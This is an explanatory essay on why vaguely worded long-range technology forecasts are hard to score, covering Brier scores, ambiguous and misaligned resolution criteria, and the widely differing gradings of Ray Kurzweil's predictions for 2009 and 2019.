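# Scoring long-range technology forecasts whose terms are vague

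## What a forecast needs before it can be scored

A long-range technology forecast, such as "human-level AI by 2045", is a statement about what a technology will be able to do, made years or decades before anyone can check it. Companies and governments plan around these forecasts, so they would like to know which forecasters tend to be right. Grading forecasts against what happened works well for elections and share prices but badly for human-level AI, because two people in 2045 could agree on every fact about the machines and still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

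The *resolution* of a forecasting question is the official decision on how it turned out, and its *resolution criteria* are the written conditions for making that decision. "Human-level AI by 2045" has no such criteria, so whoever grades it has to supply them, and several choices are reasonable. One is passing a Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell the machine from a person. Another is matching people on a fixed list of tests. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), a review of AI predictions going back to the 1950s, uses "AI" to mean a machine capable of "human-comparable cognitive performance", which is broader than any list and much harder to check. An economist might instead ask whether machines do most of the work that people used to do for pay, or whether they do all of it more cheaply than people can.

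Suppose that in 2045 chat programs can fool expert judges for hours at a time and outscore nearly everyone on written exams in every subject. Machines do the work that took up two-fifths of people's paid hours in 2025. Most of that is office work, and nurses and plumbers still cost less than any robot.

| Reading of "human-level AI" | Did it arrive by 2045? |
|---|---|
| Passes a Turing test | Yes |
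| Matches people on a list of written tests | Yes |
| Human-comparable cognitive performance | Graders could argue either way |
| Does most paid work | No |
| Does all work more cheaply than people | No |

A bet on AI timelines shows, on a small scale, how the choice of tasks can determine whether a milestone counts as reached. The Manifold prediction-market question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* concerned two sceptics who bet that no more than one of a list of feats would happen by the end of 2025. The list included high scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major driving mistake per 100,000 miles. When AI had met the mathematics and benchmark conditions, it had still met neither of the other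 two. The milestone would therefore have counted as reached if the list had contained only the mathematics and benchmark conditions, but not if it had contained only the robot and driving conditions.

Parallel Forecast's *Open Problems*, a set of notes towards a shared dictionary for forecasters, uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, the usual term today for human-level AI) as its key example of a big, vague, important term. Its options include numbering the meanings (AGI.d1, AGI.d2 and so on) and sticking to a single definition. Numbering would help with new forecasts, but someone grading an old one still wouldn't know which meaning its author had in mind.

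### The Brier score

The most common score for a forecast with a probability attached is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave human-level AI by 2045 a 70% chance gets (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event counts as having happened and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25. So in the imagined 2045, the 70% forecast scores better than a 50% forecast on the Turing-test reading and worse on the paid-work reading, although the facts are the same in both cases.

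A forecast that gives an event probability q receives a grade of (1 − q)² if the event is judged to have happened and q² if it is not. The two grades differ by |2q − 1|, which is 0 at 50%, 0.4 at 70% and 0.8 at 90%. Bolder forecasts therefore have grades that depend more on how someone reads their terms, which is unfortunate because people most want to grade bold forecasts.

Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and states q. The expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so stating p gives the lowest expected penalty. A rule with that property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Without the squaring, the rule would reward exaggeration.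 Someone who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting their true probability that the question will resolve yes. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that machines will pass a Turing test by 2045 and a 20% chance that they will do all work more cheaply than people. If the question could mean either and the grader seems equally likely to choose each reading, the best answer is 50%, which is honest but hides both of the forecaster's views about machines.

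### Date, probability, condition

Many public forecasts are too incomplete for this problem to arise. In a 2015 master class for the website Edge, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring political experts, said that pundits usually make vivid statements without conditions, a time frame or a likelihood, so that nobody can assess their accuracy.

A forecast with no date can never be proved wrong, and one that gives only an earliest date is almost as hard to disprove. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, a tally of 273 public predictions about meat that companies grow from animal cells, includes the scientist Mark Post's 2017 estimate that he was "at least three years" from selling a product. Any wait of three years or more makes that true, even if the product never goes on sale. The paper read the estimate literally and counted it as correct, along with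 two other "at least" predictions. Of the 65 predictions about cultured meat reaching the market that it could resolve, it marked nine correct. A stricter grader might fail those three and a fourth that depended on whether a chicken nugget sold at a loss was "commercially viable", leaving five. The predictions as a group were far too optimistic on either count, so wording can decide the grade of a single forecast and still make little difference to the overall verdict when most of the forecasts failed.

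The same tally could not measure calibration, meaning whether things that people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, because few of the predictions included a numerical probability. Words are a poor substitute for numbers because one phrase can cover a wide range of probabilities. In *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious*, Tetlock (2016) wrote that "it might happen" can mean anything from 0.09 to 0.64, and "it's a real possibility" anything from 0.22 to 0.89. If the event happens, a forecast of "it might happen" has a Brier score of 0.83 when read as 0.09 and 0.13 when read as 0.64.

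A missing condition is the hardest omission to spot, because a forecast can sound definite without one. In April 2007 Steve Ballmer, then the chief executive of Microsoft, said there was "no chance that the iPhone is going to get any significant market share". The remark has appeared on lists of terrible predictions ever since, and Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, an article for managers, used it to show how badly people judge uncertain events. Yet Tetlock's book of the same name shows how ambiguous the remark is. According to Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*, a summary of the book's argument, the iPhone had 42% of the American smartphone market but 6% of the world mobile phone market. Ballmer did give a probability, since "no chance" means roughly zero, but he left out the market, the date and the size of a "significant" share. His Brier score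 is therefore about 0 or about 1, the two ends of the scale, depending on how the remark is read.

The rest of Ballmer's statement helps his case somewhat. Fortune's *Dumb iPhone predictions* (2008) printed the longer version, in which he said he would rather have Microsoft's software in 60%, 70% or 80% of the 1.3 billion phones sold than in the 2% or 3% that Apple might get. So he seems to have meant all phones worldwide. Apple's 6% share looks small beside 60%, but it is two or three times what he guessed. Unless the scoring rule allows for partial truth, a grader has to pick one of those facts and ignore the other.

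*Operationalization* means replacing a vague term with conditions that people can check, such as replacing "significant market share" with "at least 10% of all phones sold worldwide in 2012". A grader who does this after the outcome is known also knows which version makes the forecaster look good. Armstrong and Sotala had to operationalize old AI predictions, including one of an "Omega point" in 2040 that left readers to work out what would count as one. They advise looking for the most reasonable checkable version of a claim, without broadening claims one dislikes or narrowing claims one favours, and they admit that the original author may not accept the result. The advice is good, but two fair-minded people could follow it and still choose different markets for scoring Ballmer's forecast.

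Their own results have a related weakness. They reduced 95 predictions to one date each for the arrival of AI and found that the experts contradicted one another considerably. Some of that disagreement may be about what a machine would have to do to count as AI, and a single date per prediction isn't enough to distinguish it from disagreement about when AI will arrive.

### Ambiguous questions and misaligned ones

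Writing the criteria in advance removes the temptation to choose a flattering version later, but the question can still be badly specified. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, which Gil wrote in 2021 as a visiting fellow at the research group Rethink Priorities, describes two ways this can happen. A question is *ambiguous* if its criteria leave it unclear which outcomes count, and *misaligned* if its criteria, even if clear, miss what the asker wanted to know.

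Gil's example of ambiguity is a seemingly careful 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris. The proposition was that by the end of 2021 a restaurant would regularly sell an item made primarily of a cultured animal product for a menu price under $100. In December 2020 a private members' club in Singapore began selling chicken nuggets that were about 70% cultured meat, for the equivalent of about $17. By October 2021 the club had stopped, blaming production delays, and hoped to resume by the end of the year. It later offered about ten takeaway portions a week, at Thursday lunchtime, and a volunteer who tried twice to order some failed both times.

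The price and the meat content met the terms, but it was unclear whether a members' club is a restaurant and whether ten portions on a Thursday counts as "regularly". Gil also reports a dispute over whether "by" meant that sales had to be regular in the period leading up to the deadline, or only at some earlier time. "Sells" was in question too, because another candidate, a company's test kitchen, gave its food away at first. The two sides brought in an arbiter, who made a ruling but was still not certain afterwards that it was correct.

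Metaculus' *A restaurant serving cultured meat by 2021?* (2017), a question on a forecasting platform where people compete for points, was much easier to score. It resolved Yes on 19 December 2020, the day of the first sale in Singapore. Its headline does not include "regularly", the word in the bet that came closest to what most people would want to know, which is whether cultured meat had become something a person could go out and eat.

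The standard case of misalignment is a contract on the betting exchange Tradesports that would pay $100 if North Korea launched a test missile that left the country's airspace by 31 July 2006. *A Predictions Markets Mess* (Fortnow, 2006) reports that North Korea fired missiles on 4 July but the contract paid nothing, because its small print required the US Department of Defense to confirm that the missiles had left North Korean airspace. The department declined, saying that such details were a matter of national intelligence. *When a Nork Missile Launch is Not a Nork Missile Launch* (skirchner, 2006), a post by an economics blogger, reproduces the exchange's mid-July statement that it had asked the department directly, had received no confirmation, and would not settle the contract on anyone else's word.

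Fortnow complained that such a contract predicts Pentagon announcements and no longer predicts launches. Gil is more forgiving and points out that the loss fell on the traders, who had apparently assumed, wrongly, that the Pentagon would confirm any launch. Because of that assumption, the price before July was a usable forecast of launches. Had the traders foreseen the problem, they would have priced in the Pentagon's silence, and people reading the price would have lost that forecast.

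Traders did not fully agree on what the contract was really about. A trader posting as james (2006), in *north korean contract*, a thread on a discussion list about prediction markets, argued that the contract's spirit was whether North Korea would show clear aggression towards its neighbours, as judged by the Pentagon, so paying nothing was right. Another member of the list replied that the spirit was whether North Korea would test any missiles, that seven had flown, and that a Pentagon spokesman had confirmed it by private email. If so, the letter of the contract was in doubt as well. A third member pointed out that paying out on the spirit would cheat everyone who had read the rules and bet the other way.

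The other well-known example comes from the forecasting tournament that Tetlock and his colleagues entered in 2011. One question was meant to capture the risk of Chinese military aggression at sea, but it was settled when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Moore, Swift and colleagues reprint the tournament's questions in *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. The one that fits was about the chance of a "lethal confrontation involving government forces", in either the East or the South China Sea, before the end of 2011. It closed on 11 December, about three weeks early. The stabbing met its terms because there was a death and the coast guard is a government force. Barbara Mellers, one of the tournament's leaders, took the outcome as a sign of how hard life is to predict. That seems to understate the fault in the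 question, since even a perfect understanding of Chinese naval policy would not have helped a forecaster predict the stabbing.

### Why tighter wording does not settle it

The organisers tried again six weeks later with a question that opened on 23 January 2012. It was about a "significant" lethal confrontation, with an asterisk pointing to a definition. This wording was closer to what they cared about, but "significant" is also the word that makes Ballmer's forecast so hard to score. Scoring the new question therefore depends entirely on the definition.

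Later versions were more literal. Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation in the South or East China* (2018) required a clash between the military, militia or law enforcement personnel of China and those of another country that killed at least one of them. This rules out violence by ordinary fishermen, but some cases could still be disputed because, as the question's background mentions, Chinese forces have posed as fishermen. Good Judgment Open's *When will there be a lethal confrontation* (2024) named China and the Philippines and required two deaths. Few people could dispute how that question should resolve, but it would not count a battle between China and Vietnam, or a collision that killed one Filipino sailor, even if the collision started a war.

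Each condition added to a question removes a possible dispute but adds a way the important event could happen without counting. Gil concludes that some ambiguity can be worth keeping when nobody can find wording that is clear and captures what matters, provided that a trusted arbiter will resolve the question according to its spirit. Forecasters must then predict the arbiter's judgment too. Expert judges require time and money, and some forecasters will avoid a question that might depend on one person's opinion. The platform can also annul an unclear question, but then nobody who worked on it receives a score. Gil also suggests asking several precisely worded questions around the vague one. This spreads the risk of a bad definition but divides forecasters' attention, which is scarce on a platform that relies on volunteers.

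Definitions of "human-level AI" also differ in how closely they match what people mean and how easily they can be scored. "Human-comparable cognitive performance" is closest to what people have in mind, but they would argue endlessly about whether it had been reached. A list of tests would give a clear result but would probably not satisfy anyone because, as Lewis writes in *General capability*, people seldom care about a benchmark score itself, only about the ability it stands for, such as software engineering.

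Even short-range forecasts can have vague terms. *It's Not on the House*, an article from the law firm Steptoe, describes how Kalshi and Polymarket, two large prediction markets, had to decide whether the rapper Cardi B had "performed" at Bad Bunny's halftime show. She had appeared briefly in the background without a microphone, and contracts worth millions of dollars depended on whether that counted as performing.

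Long horizons still make both defects worse. They allow more time for something the writer never imagined, such as a restaurant that is also a club and sells nuggets on Thursdays. They also allow more time for a measure to stop tracking what it was chosen to measure. Gil gives two examples. A news outlet can close before the question is due, which leaves the criteria with nothing to refer to, or an organisation can survive but change its methods or leadership, so that its reports no longer mean what they did. Such problems can arise within a year. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Good Judgment ran questions on how many cases would be "reported/estimated" by 31 March 2021, and the slash seemed harmless at first. As it became clear how many infections the tests were missing, the reported and estimated totals moved far apart, and forecasters spent part of their effort guessing which one would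 count.

The tournament's organisers could rewrite their question within weeks of the stabbing, but a forecast for 2045 can't be reworded without starting the forecast period again. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) describes some small exercises that accompanied Tetlock's main study of expert judgement, in which people made forecasts 10, 25, 50 and 100 years ahead. The questions needed suitable difficulty as well as suitable wording, since asking who will be president of the United States in 25 years is too hard to test anyone's skill. The 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. The 100-year forecasts come due in 2097, and whoever grades them will have to use the original wording.

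## Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. It contains well over a hundred statements about 2009 and about a hundred about 2019, many of them quite specific. People have since graded both sets, and their scores for 2009 range from 30% to 94% correct.

Kurzweil himself gave his predictions the highest scores. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Together these make 102 out of 108, or 94%. The science journalist John Rennie, who was sceptical about the 94%, recounted the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery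 Futurism* (2010). Later that year, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) went through the predictions one at a time, now counting 147. He marked 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 review of AI predictions, wanted a more independent grade. He counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the chapter on 2009, drew ten at random and marked them himself. Five were true to some extent, four were false to some extent, and he couldn't classify the other one. Because the sample was small, he checked whether an unlucky draw could explain the gap between his result and Kurzweil's 86%. He assumed that every prediction had the same unknown chance of being true, treated all values of that chance as equally likely at first, and updated on his ten marks. The average estimate was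 about 54%, with roughly a 1% chance that the true rate was 86% or higher. Changing two doubtful marks in Kurzweil's favour raised that chance only to about 6%. An unlucky draw was therefore a poor explanation, and it was more likely that Armstrong had marked too harshly or Kurzweil too kindly.

For a larger test, Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, broke the predictions into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on the forum LessWrong and on Reddit to assess them. Eighteen people offered and nine did the work, according to his companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*. Each of the nine received the statements in a different random order, so that those who gave up early would not all have marked the same ones. They rated each statement as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011, two years after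 the predicted date.

The nine assessors gave 531 marks, of which 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. Volunteers on Youtopia, a site where people earned points for good works, did a separate assessment and were harsher, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong trusted the Youtopia result less because that assessment was not randomised.

Even here, the percentage depends on how the marks are counted. A strict reader could report 27%, the share of the nine volunteers' marks that were a plain "true". A generous reader could leave out the undecided marks and report 48%, which is still far below 86%.

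The software engineer Dan Luu published a far lower score in 2022, but for a different list. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had repeated the 86% in an article that pointed readers to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu found 59 of that list's bulleted items clear enough to rate and judged four of them (7%) correct. Adding some arguable ones raises the score to 7 out of 62, or 11%. The items have dates from 1985 to 2019, so the 7% is not a grade for 2009 and isn't directly comparable with the other scores. Luu still thinks it extremely implausible that any survey of Kurzweil's predictions would reach 86%.

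| Grader | What they graded | Right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, later in 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong alone | 10 paragraphs about 2009 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | Statements about 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
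| Luu | 59 items from Wikipedia, 1985 to 2019 | 7% | Left out | 93% |

### The 2019 grading

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, using 105 statements and many more assessors. Thirty-four people made 3,078 judgments in total, and 24 of them marked every statement. In his call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he asked them to read ambiguous words in whatever way seemed natural and to ignore how trivial a statement was. Slashdot summarised the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% cannot decide, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions did much worse than his ten-year ones.

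With that many assessors, Armstrong could also measure how much they agreed. For each statement he calculated the standard deviation of the marks, with "true" as 1 and "false" as 5. It is 0 if everyone gives the same mark and 2 if half the assessors say "true" and half say "false". Equal numbers of all five marks would give 1.4. The average over the 105 statements was 0.97, so a typical mark was about one step away from the average mark for its statement. That is reasonable agreement for volunteers working without shared definitions, but agreement varied widely between statements.

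The assessors agreed completely on five statements, all about virtual reality, and marked each one "false". Kurzweil had expected phone calls to routinely include three-dimensional images, and people to be unable to tell whether a companion was really in the room. He had also expected an "all-enveloping tactile environment" to be widely available and fully convincing. Medical examinations and sex would often take place in it, and people would often prefer virtual sex even when their partner was nearby. These statements are worded no more precisely than the rest of the book. People could disagree about what counts as "widely available" or "fully convincing", but virtual reality in 2019 fell so far short of the description that every sensible reading led to the same mark. Vague wording makes a prediction hard to score only when some sensible readings make it true and others make it false.

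The assessors disagreed most about a statement that computation "is everywhere", so that a student's lack of a computer "is rarely an issue". The standard deviation of their marks was 1.7, about what it would be if three-quarters of them had said "false" and a quarter "true", or the reverse. Armstrong suspected that the disagreement came from the words "everywhere" and "rarely an issue", and from uncertainty about who might find it an issue. Someone thinking of American university students and someone thinking of all the world's schoolchildren could easily give opposite marks.

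The next statement was that electronic devices had "fully replaced" rotating memories, meaning hard disks, and other electromechanical parts. Assessors' marks for it had a standard deviation of 1.6. By 2019 most new phones, tablets and thin laptops had no spinning disk, but data centres were still full of them. Armstrong thought the statement was false, and he was right if "fully" is taken literally. Assessors who gave it a better mark presumably read "fully" as "mostly".

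The statement most often marked "cannot decide" was that it was now "fully recognized" that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own wiring. It was hard to find any prediction in this statement, since anatomists had distinguished regions of the brain centuries before 1999. In the book, it introduces a passage about how engineers would copy the brain's methods.

Luu objects to how Armstrong added up the marks. The 12% for "true" is a share of all the marks that assessors gave, and doesn't directly measure how many statements they collectively thought true. Luu averaged the marks for each statement and found that only three of the 105 averages, or about 3%, rounded to "true". Because assessors could skip statements, Luu considers the total of all the marks meaningless.

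For 2019 this seems too harsh. The 34 assessors gave 86% of the marks they could have given, and Armstrong found that leaving out the four who had skipped around did not change the results to two significant figures. Averaging also pulls scores toward the middle of the scale. If 70% of assessors mark a statement 1 and the other 30% mark it 5, the average is 2.2, which rounds to "weakly true" even though most people said "true". At the other end, 52% of the marks were "false" but only 32 statements, or 30%, had an average of 4.5 or more. Luu's 3% is therefore low partly because assessors disagreed, and should not be read as a stricter count of Kurzweil's successes.

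Luu's complaint is stronger against the 2009 grading, in which each statement received only about three marks, so one severe or generous rater could decide a statement's result. Luu counts eight raters and says that only Armstrong marked every statement, while Armstrong counts nine and credits a volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, with marking the whole list. The average is about three marks per statement on either count.

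### Cutting up the text

People have divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 63 paragraphs, 108 predictions, 147 predictions and 172 statements, although nobody disputes what he wrote. His own grade fell from 94% when he counted 108 predictions to 86% when he counted 147. He may have changed a few marks, but the main visible difference is the 39 added predictions, which had a lower success rate. If all the old marks stayed the same, he gave full or near-full credit to 25 of the 39, or 64%.

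Splitting a sentence into several predictions tends to help a forecaster who puts safe claims beside bold ones. Early in the 2009 chapter, in a passage that IEEE Spectrum reprints, Kurzweil wrote that people would mainly use portable computers, and that these would be much lighter and thinner than the notebooks of ten years before. He counted that sentence as two predictions and marked both correct. He also counted separately, and marked correct, the predictions that most users would keep digital objects on servers at home or in the office and that those objects would include early virtual reality environments.

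The clearest case is Kurzweil's prediction that intelligent roads, on which cars drive themselves, would be in use mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be "predominantly conventional". Armstrong assessed that paragraph as a whole and marked it false. In the volunteers' list it became two statements, and one assessor reported marking the intelligent roads false and the conventional ones true. Kurzweil's remark about conventional roads thus raised the score from zero out of one to one out of two. Other readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* argued about whether that was fair. One said that "A, though B" asserts both A and B, so each deserves a mark. Another replied that the remark about local roads only clarifies the claim about intelligent ones, and that a reader would have assumed it anyway. The first reader has a point logically, but a score that treats the two claims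 as equally hard to get right isn't very useful.

Another reader scored Armstrong's original ten paragraphs, requiring every part of a paragraph to be basically right, and gave Kurzweil 10% to 20%. Armstrong had found half of the paragraphs at least weakly true. The reader added that scoring the same text sentence by sentence would have produced a higher score.

Splitting predictions into separate statements can also lower a forecaster's score. If three statements make sense only when a fourth is true, a mistake in the fourth makes all four wrong. The five statements that everyone marked false for 2019 look like an example, because all of them depend on realistic virtual reality being in ordinary use, so that one mistake was counted at least five times. One commenter pointed out that successes can be overcounted in the same way, since somebody who expects chips to keep improving could make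 separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and algorithms that would mostly succeed or fail together.

A cut can also remove the context a sentence needs. One reader of the 2019 list asked what Kurzweil was talking about in a statement that began "The issue is complicated by" and concerned employees spending more of their time learning.

Luu's list has the opposite problem, because Wikipedia's editors had condensed and combined the predictions. Armstrong's assessors thought Kurzweil's two most accurate statements for 2019 were that a human underclass would continue to be an issue, and that privacy would be a major political issue despite strong encryption. On Luu's list, the nearest line about the underclass says that its basic needs are met. The line about privacy also says that public places and workplaces are "ubiquitously monitored" and that all actions are recorded permanently.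 Luu marked both lines wrong, and it is hard to disagree given their wording.

No single way to split a prediction into separate statements is correct, but a grader can choose one before looking at the outcomes and publish the result, as Armstrong did by releasing his statements and the marks. Kurzweil also published his list, but he drew it up after 2009, when he could see which parts of a sentence had come true.

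### "Common", "typical" and "used"

The graders often give different marks even when they are grading roughly the same sentence. For the four predictions below, Kurzweil's wordings come from his own analysis, and Luu's are Wikipedia's shorter wordings of the same ideas.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's mark | A critic's mark |
|---|---|---|
| "Cables are disappearing", with wireless links between computer parts | Correct | Armstrong: weakly true; Luu: wrong |
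| Computer displays built into eyeglasses "are also used" | Correct | Luu: wrong |
| Computers range in size from rings, pins and credit cards to books | Essentially correct | Luu: wrong |
| People create most text by dictating to a computer | Partially correct | Armstrong: false |

Kurzweil defends his prediction about cables by saying he wrote that they were disappearing, not that they had gone. He is right about the wording, but a prediction worded that way could hardly fail, since a few more wireless mice each year would satisfy it. He also listed the parts that would communicate without wires: pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and "the occasional keyboard". A forum reader who checked that list in 2012 thought that microphones were probably wireless by then, displays were plainly not, and the other three mostly still used cables. If the list is part of the prediction,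 the prediction failed. Armstrong looked at the cables in his office, allowed for the general trend and rated the prediction "weakly true".

To defend his prediction about the glasses, Kurzweil points to several American military units that had used such displays and to Japanese companies that were making them for consumers. He hadn't claimed that the displays would be common, so on his reading a few users are enough. Luu answers that pilots already wore head-mounted displays in 1999. This is a strong reply because, if a few users are enough, there was nothing left to predict. Rennie raises the same objection to Kurzweil's remark in a 2005 talk that "by 2010 computers will disappear". If that only means that phones and other small devices will do many of a computer's jobs, it had already happened by 2005, when much of the audience probably had such a device in a pocket.

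The reply works as a general test. If a prediction is true at its target date under some reading, a grader can check whether it was already true under that reading when it was written. If it was, it deserves no credit. Graders can run this test without agreeing on what "used" means.

In at least one disputed case, Kurzweil's reading of his own prediction is fair. He predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards, and a critic called this false, presumably thinking of laptops. The passage in the book describes devices that "make phone calls, access the Web, monitor body functions, provide directions" and so on. Hardly anything like that existed in 1999, and by April 2010 Apple had sold more than 50 million iPhones. Kurzweil is right that it would be unfair to read "portable computer" as shops used the term in 2009, but he weakens the point by also counting cameras and MP3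 players, most of which did none of those things.

Words for quantity cause the most trouble. Kurzweil wrote that people "typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", linked in a network. To reach a dozen, he imagined a person at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player and a headset in their pockets, and a notebook computer and a printer within reach. He thought this came close, and that multi-core processors would soon take the total past twelve, because he counted each core as a computer. Rennie asked how many people carry that many devices, and how many of the devices are networked beyond a phone and its earpiece. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* objected that a multi-core processor is not several computers, and was not in 1990 either.

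The same commenter suggested that the whole dispute comes from how Kurzweil uses "common" and "typical". Most people call a thing common if they aren't surprised to see it, and typical if they would be surprised not to. Kurzweil seems to call things "typical" when they are merely unsurprising and "common" when they are on sale somewhere. If so, he consistently describes technologies as one step more widespread than his readers would. The effect is largest for technologies that are on sale but not yet in most homes, as many are ten years after someone forecasts them.

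Strict reading can also be arbitrary. Luu marked the prediction about computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books wrong because it joined the sizes with "and", even though book-sized computers existed. A forecaster who had listed only books would have predicted less and received full marks.

### What the graders knew

Some of the gap comes from differences in what people knew about existing technology, rather than from vague wording. Kurzweil, who follows new technology for a living, complained that critics didn't know what already existed. His best example is speech translation by phone. He wrote that there were no translating telephones on the market in June 2009, but by December there were popular apps for several kinds of phone, so a critic who had last checked in the summer would have been out of date. At least one reader of Armstrong's ten paragraphs admitted that they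 would have marked a prediction false if Armstrong hadn't linked to a newspaper story showing that the systems existed.

Kurzweil could also be mistaken about the present, usually by overestimating how far a technology had spread. He had predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be in common use by 2009. In January 2010 he said that many, "if not most", semiconductors were already of this kind. Rennie replied with a 2008 market survey, which projected that even in 2015 such chips would make up about a quarter of the memory market and about 6% of the rest. In his later analysis Kurzweil limited the claim to image sensors and chips with tiny moving parts, and cited a forecast of 6% of the whole semiconductor market by 2015. He still maintained that the prediction was not false. By then he and Rennie were using similar numbers, and they were again disagreeing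 about what "common" meant.

A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* proposed showing the assessors Kurzweil's evidence for each prediction and counting how many changed their marks, to find out how much their ignorance had mattered. This experiment would separate disputes about facts from disputes about language, which the published percentages cannot do.

Assessors have to look things up to be well informed, but doing so is likely to show them whose predictions they are marking. An admirer's or sceptic's opinion of Kurzweil would then affect the marks. When readers of *Checking Kurzweil's track record*, a post from the planning of the 2009 exercise, discussed whether the volunteers could work without knowing the author, the answer was that their research would probably reveal his identity. Another reader suggested giving half the raters each prediction in reverse, so that "technology X will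 be ubiquitous" became "technology X will not be ubiquitous". The reader guessed that the shares agreeing with the two versions would add up to more than 100%, as happens with horoscopes. If so, raters who see only the original are too ready to agree with it.

### Late arrivals

The twelve predictions that Kurzweil called "essentially correct" had not come true by the end of 2009, but he expected them to within a year or two. He defended the label with the plot of a film he was making, in which an AI character named Ramona fails a Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil has long predicted that a computer will pass the test by 2029, and he has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. He wrote that in the film's scenario Kapor would deserve the money. But he argued that his vision of the future would still be essentially correct, because his critics think he is wrong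 by centuries, or that what he predicts will never happen.

This argument is sound for judging which of two people understood the future better. A forecast that misses by four years is much better than one that misses by two hundred, and grading both "wrong" hides the difference. The argument suits the 2009 predictions less well. Few people in 1999 thought that smaller computers or wireless printers were centuries away, so getting the date right was most of the achievement. Dates also mattered to Kurzweil, who took up forecasting because he had noticed that most inventions fail through bad timing and wanted to know what the world would be like when his own projects were ready. Rennie points out that a company that had planned a 1990s product around widespread speech translation could have been in trouble.

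Giving the credit in 2010 is also a problem because anyone marking the twelve predictions then had to take Kurzweil's word about 2011 and 2012. He had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. When a critic called this "laughably wrong", he replied that IBM had one under construction for 2012. That was good evidence, but for a forecast with a later date than the one he had made.

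Lateness explains little of the gap between 86% and 42%. Without the twelve predictions that came true late, Kurzweil's score is still 115 out of 147, or 78%. Armstrong's volunteers accepted anything that had come true by 2011, so they should have credited most of those twelve too. The gap must come mainly from how the graders divided the text into predictions, how they read words like "common", and what they believed about the world.

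Some readers suspect that Kurzweil is right about what will happen but about ten years early, and one of them thought it more likely that everything takes twice as long as he says. On the first view the 2019 predictions should be mostly true in 2029, and on the second in 2039. Armstrong thought both dates would be worth a new grading, but noticed that most of the predictions would stay true once they became true. A score with no deadline would therefore keep rising almost regardless of how good the forecaster was. It could also rise for the wrong reasons. Kurzweil had expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote by 2019, and one reader observed that both predictions went from false to true in 2020 because of a pandemic. In September 2026 Kurzweil still stood by the date of his main forecast, made decades earlier for around 2029, according to the Hungarian news article *2045-re milliószorosára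 nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (ma.hu).

### How good is 42%?

Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. He thought even 30% accuracy was far better than chance, because a prediction can usually fail in many more ways than it can succeed. He was also impressed by how specific some of the statements were, including one that people would harvest spare computing power over the internet to make virtual supercomputers.

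Luu answers that boldness earns credit only if the bold predictions are the ones that succeed. On the Wikipedia list, the successes were mostly dull. For example, the world economy had not collapsed by 2019, and cochlear implants were in wide use after years of slow, steady growth. Luu imagines two people who make the same 40 boring bets and win the same seven, but one of them also makes 22 wild bets and loses them all. That person has the worse record, and the wildness of the extra bets does not excuse the losses.

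That seems right about those items, but Wikipedia's editors had not picked them at random, and Kurzweil's complaint about selection is fair. One critic had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones out of 147. Anissimov had listed seven that seemed false. A list of failures can show that a forecaster makes mistakes, but not how often. Armstrong avoided this problem by using a complete list of statements and random orders, which is the main reason to prefer his 42% to both the 86% and the 7%.

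The 42% has no baseline to compare it with. Armstrong admitted that he had no good way to work out what score chance would give, and judging in hindsight which predictions were obvious is unreliable. One reader suggested asking ordinary people which of Kurzweil's next set of predictions they agreed with, then waiting ten years to see who did better. Another thought there might be a quicker way. This reader had read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in high school when it came out, marking agreement or disagreement with each prediction in the margins, and offered to check whether the book was still at home.

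## Other futurists, and why their graders disagree

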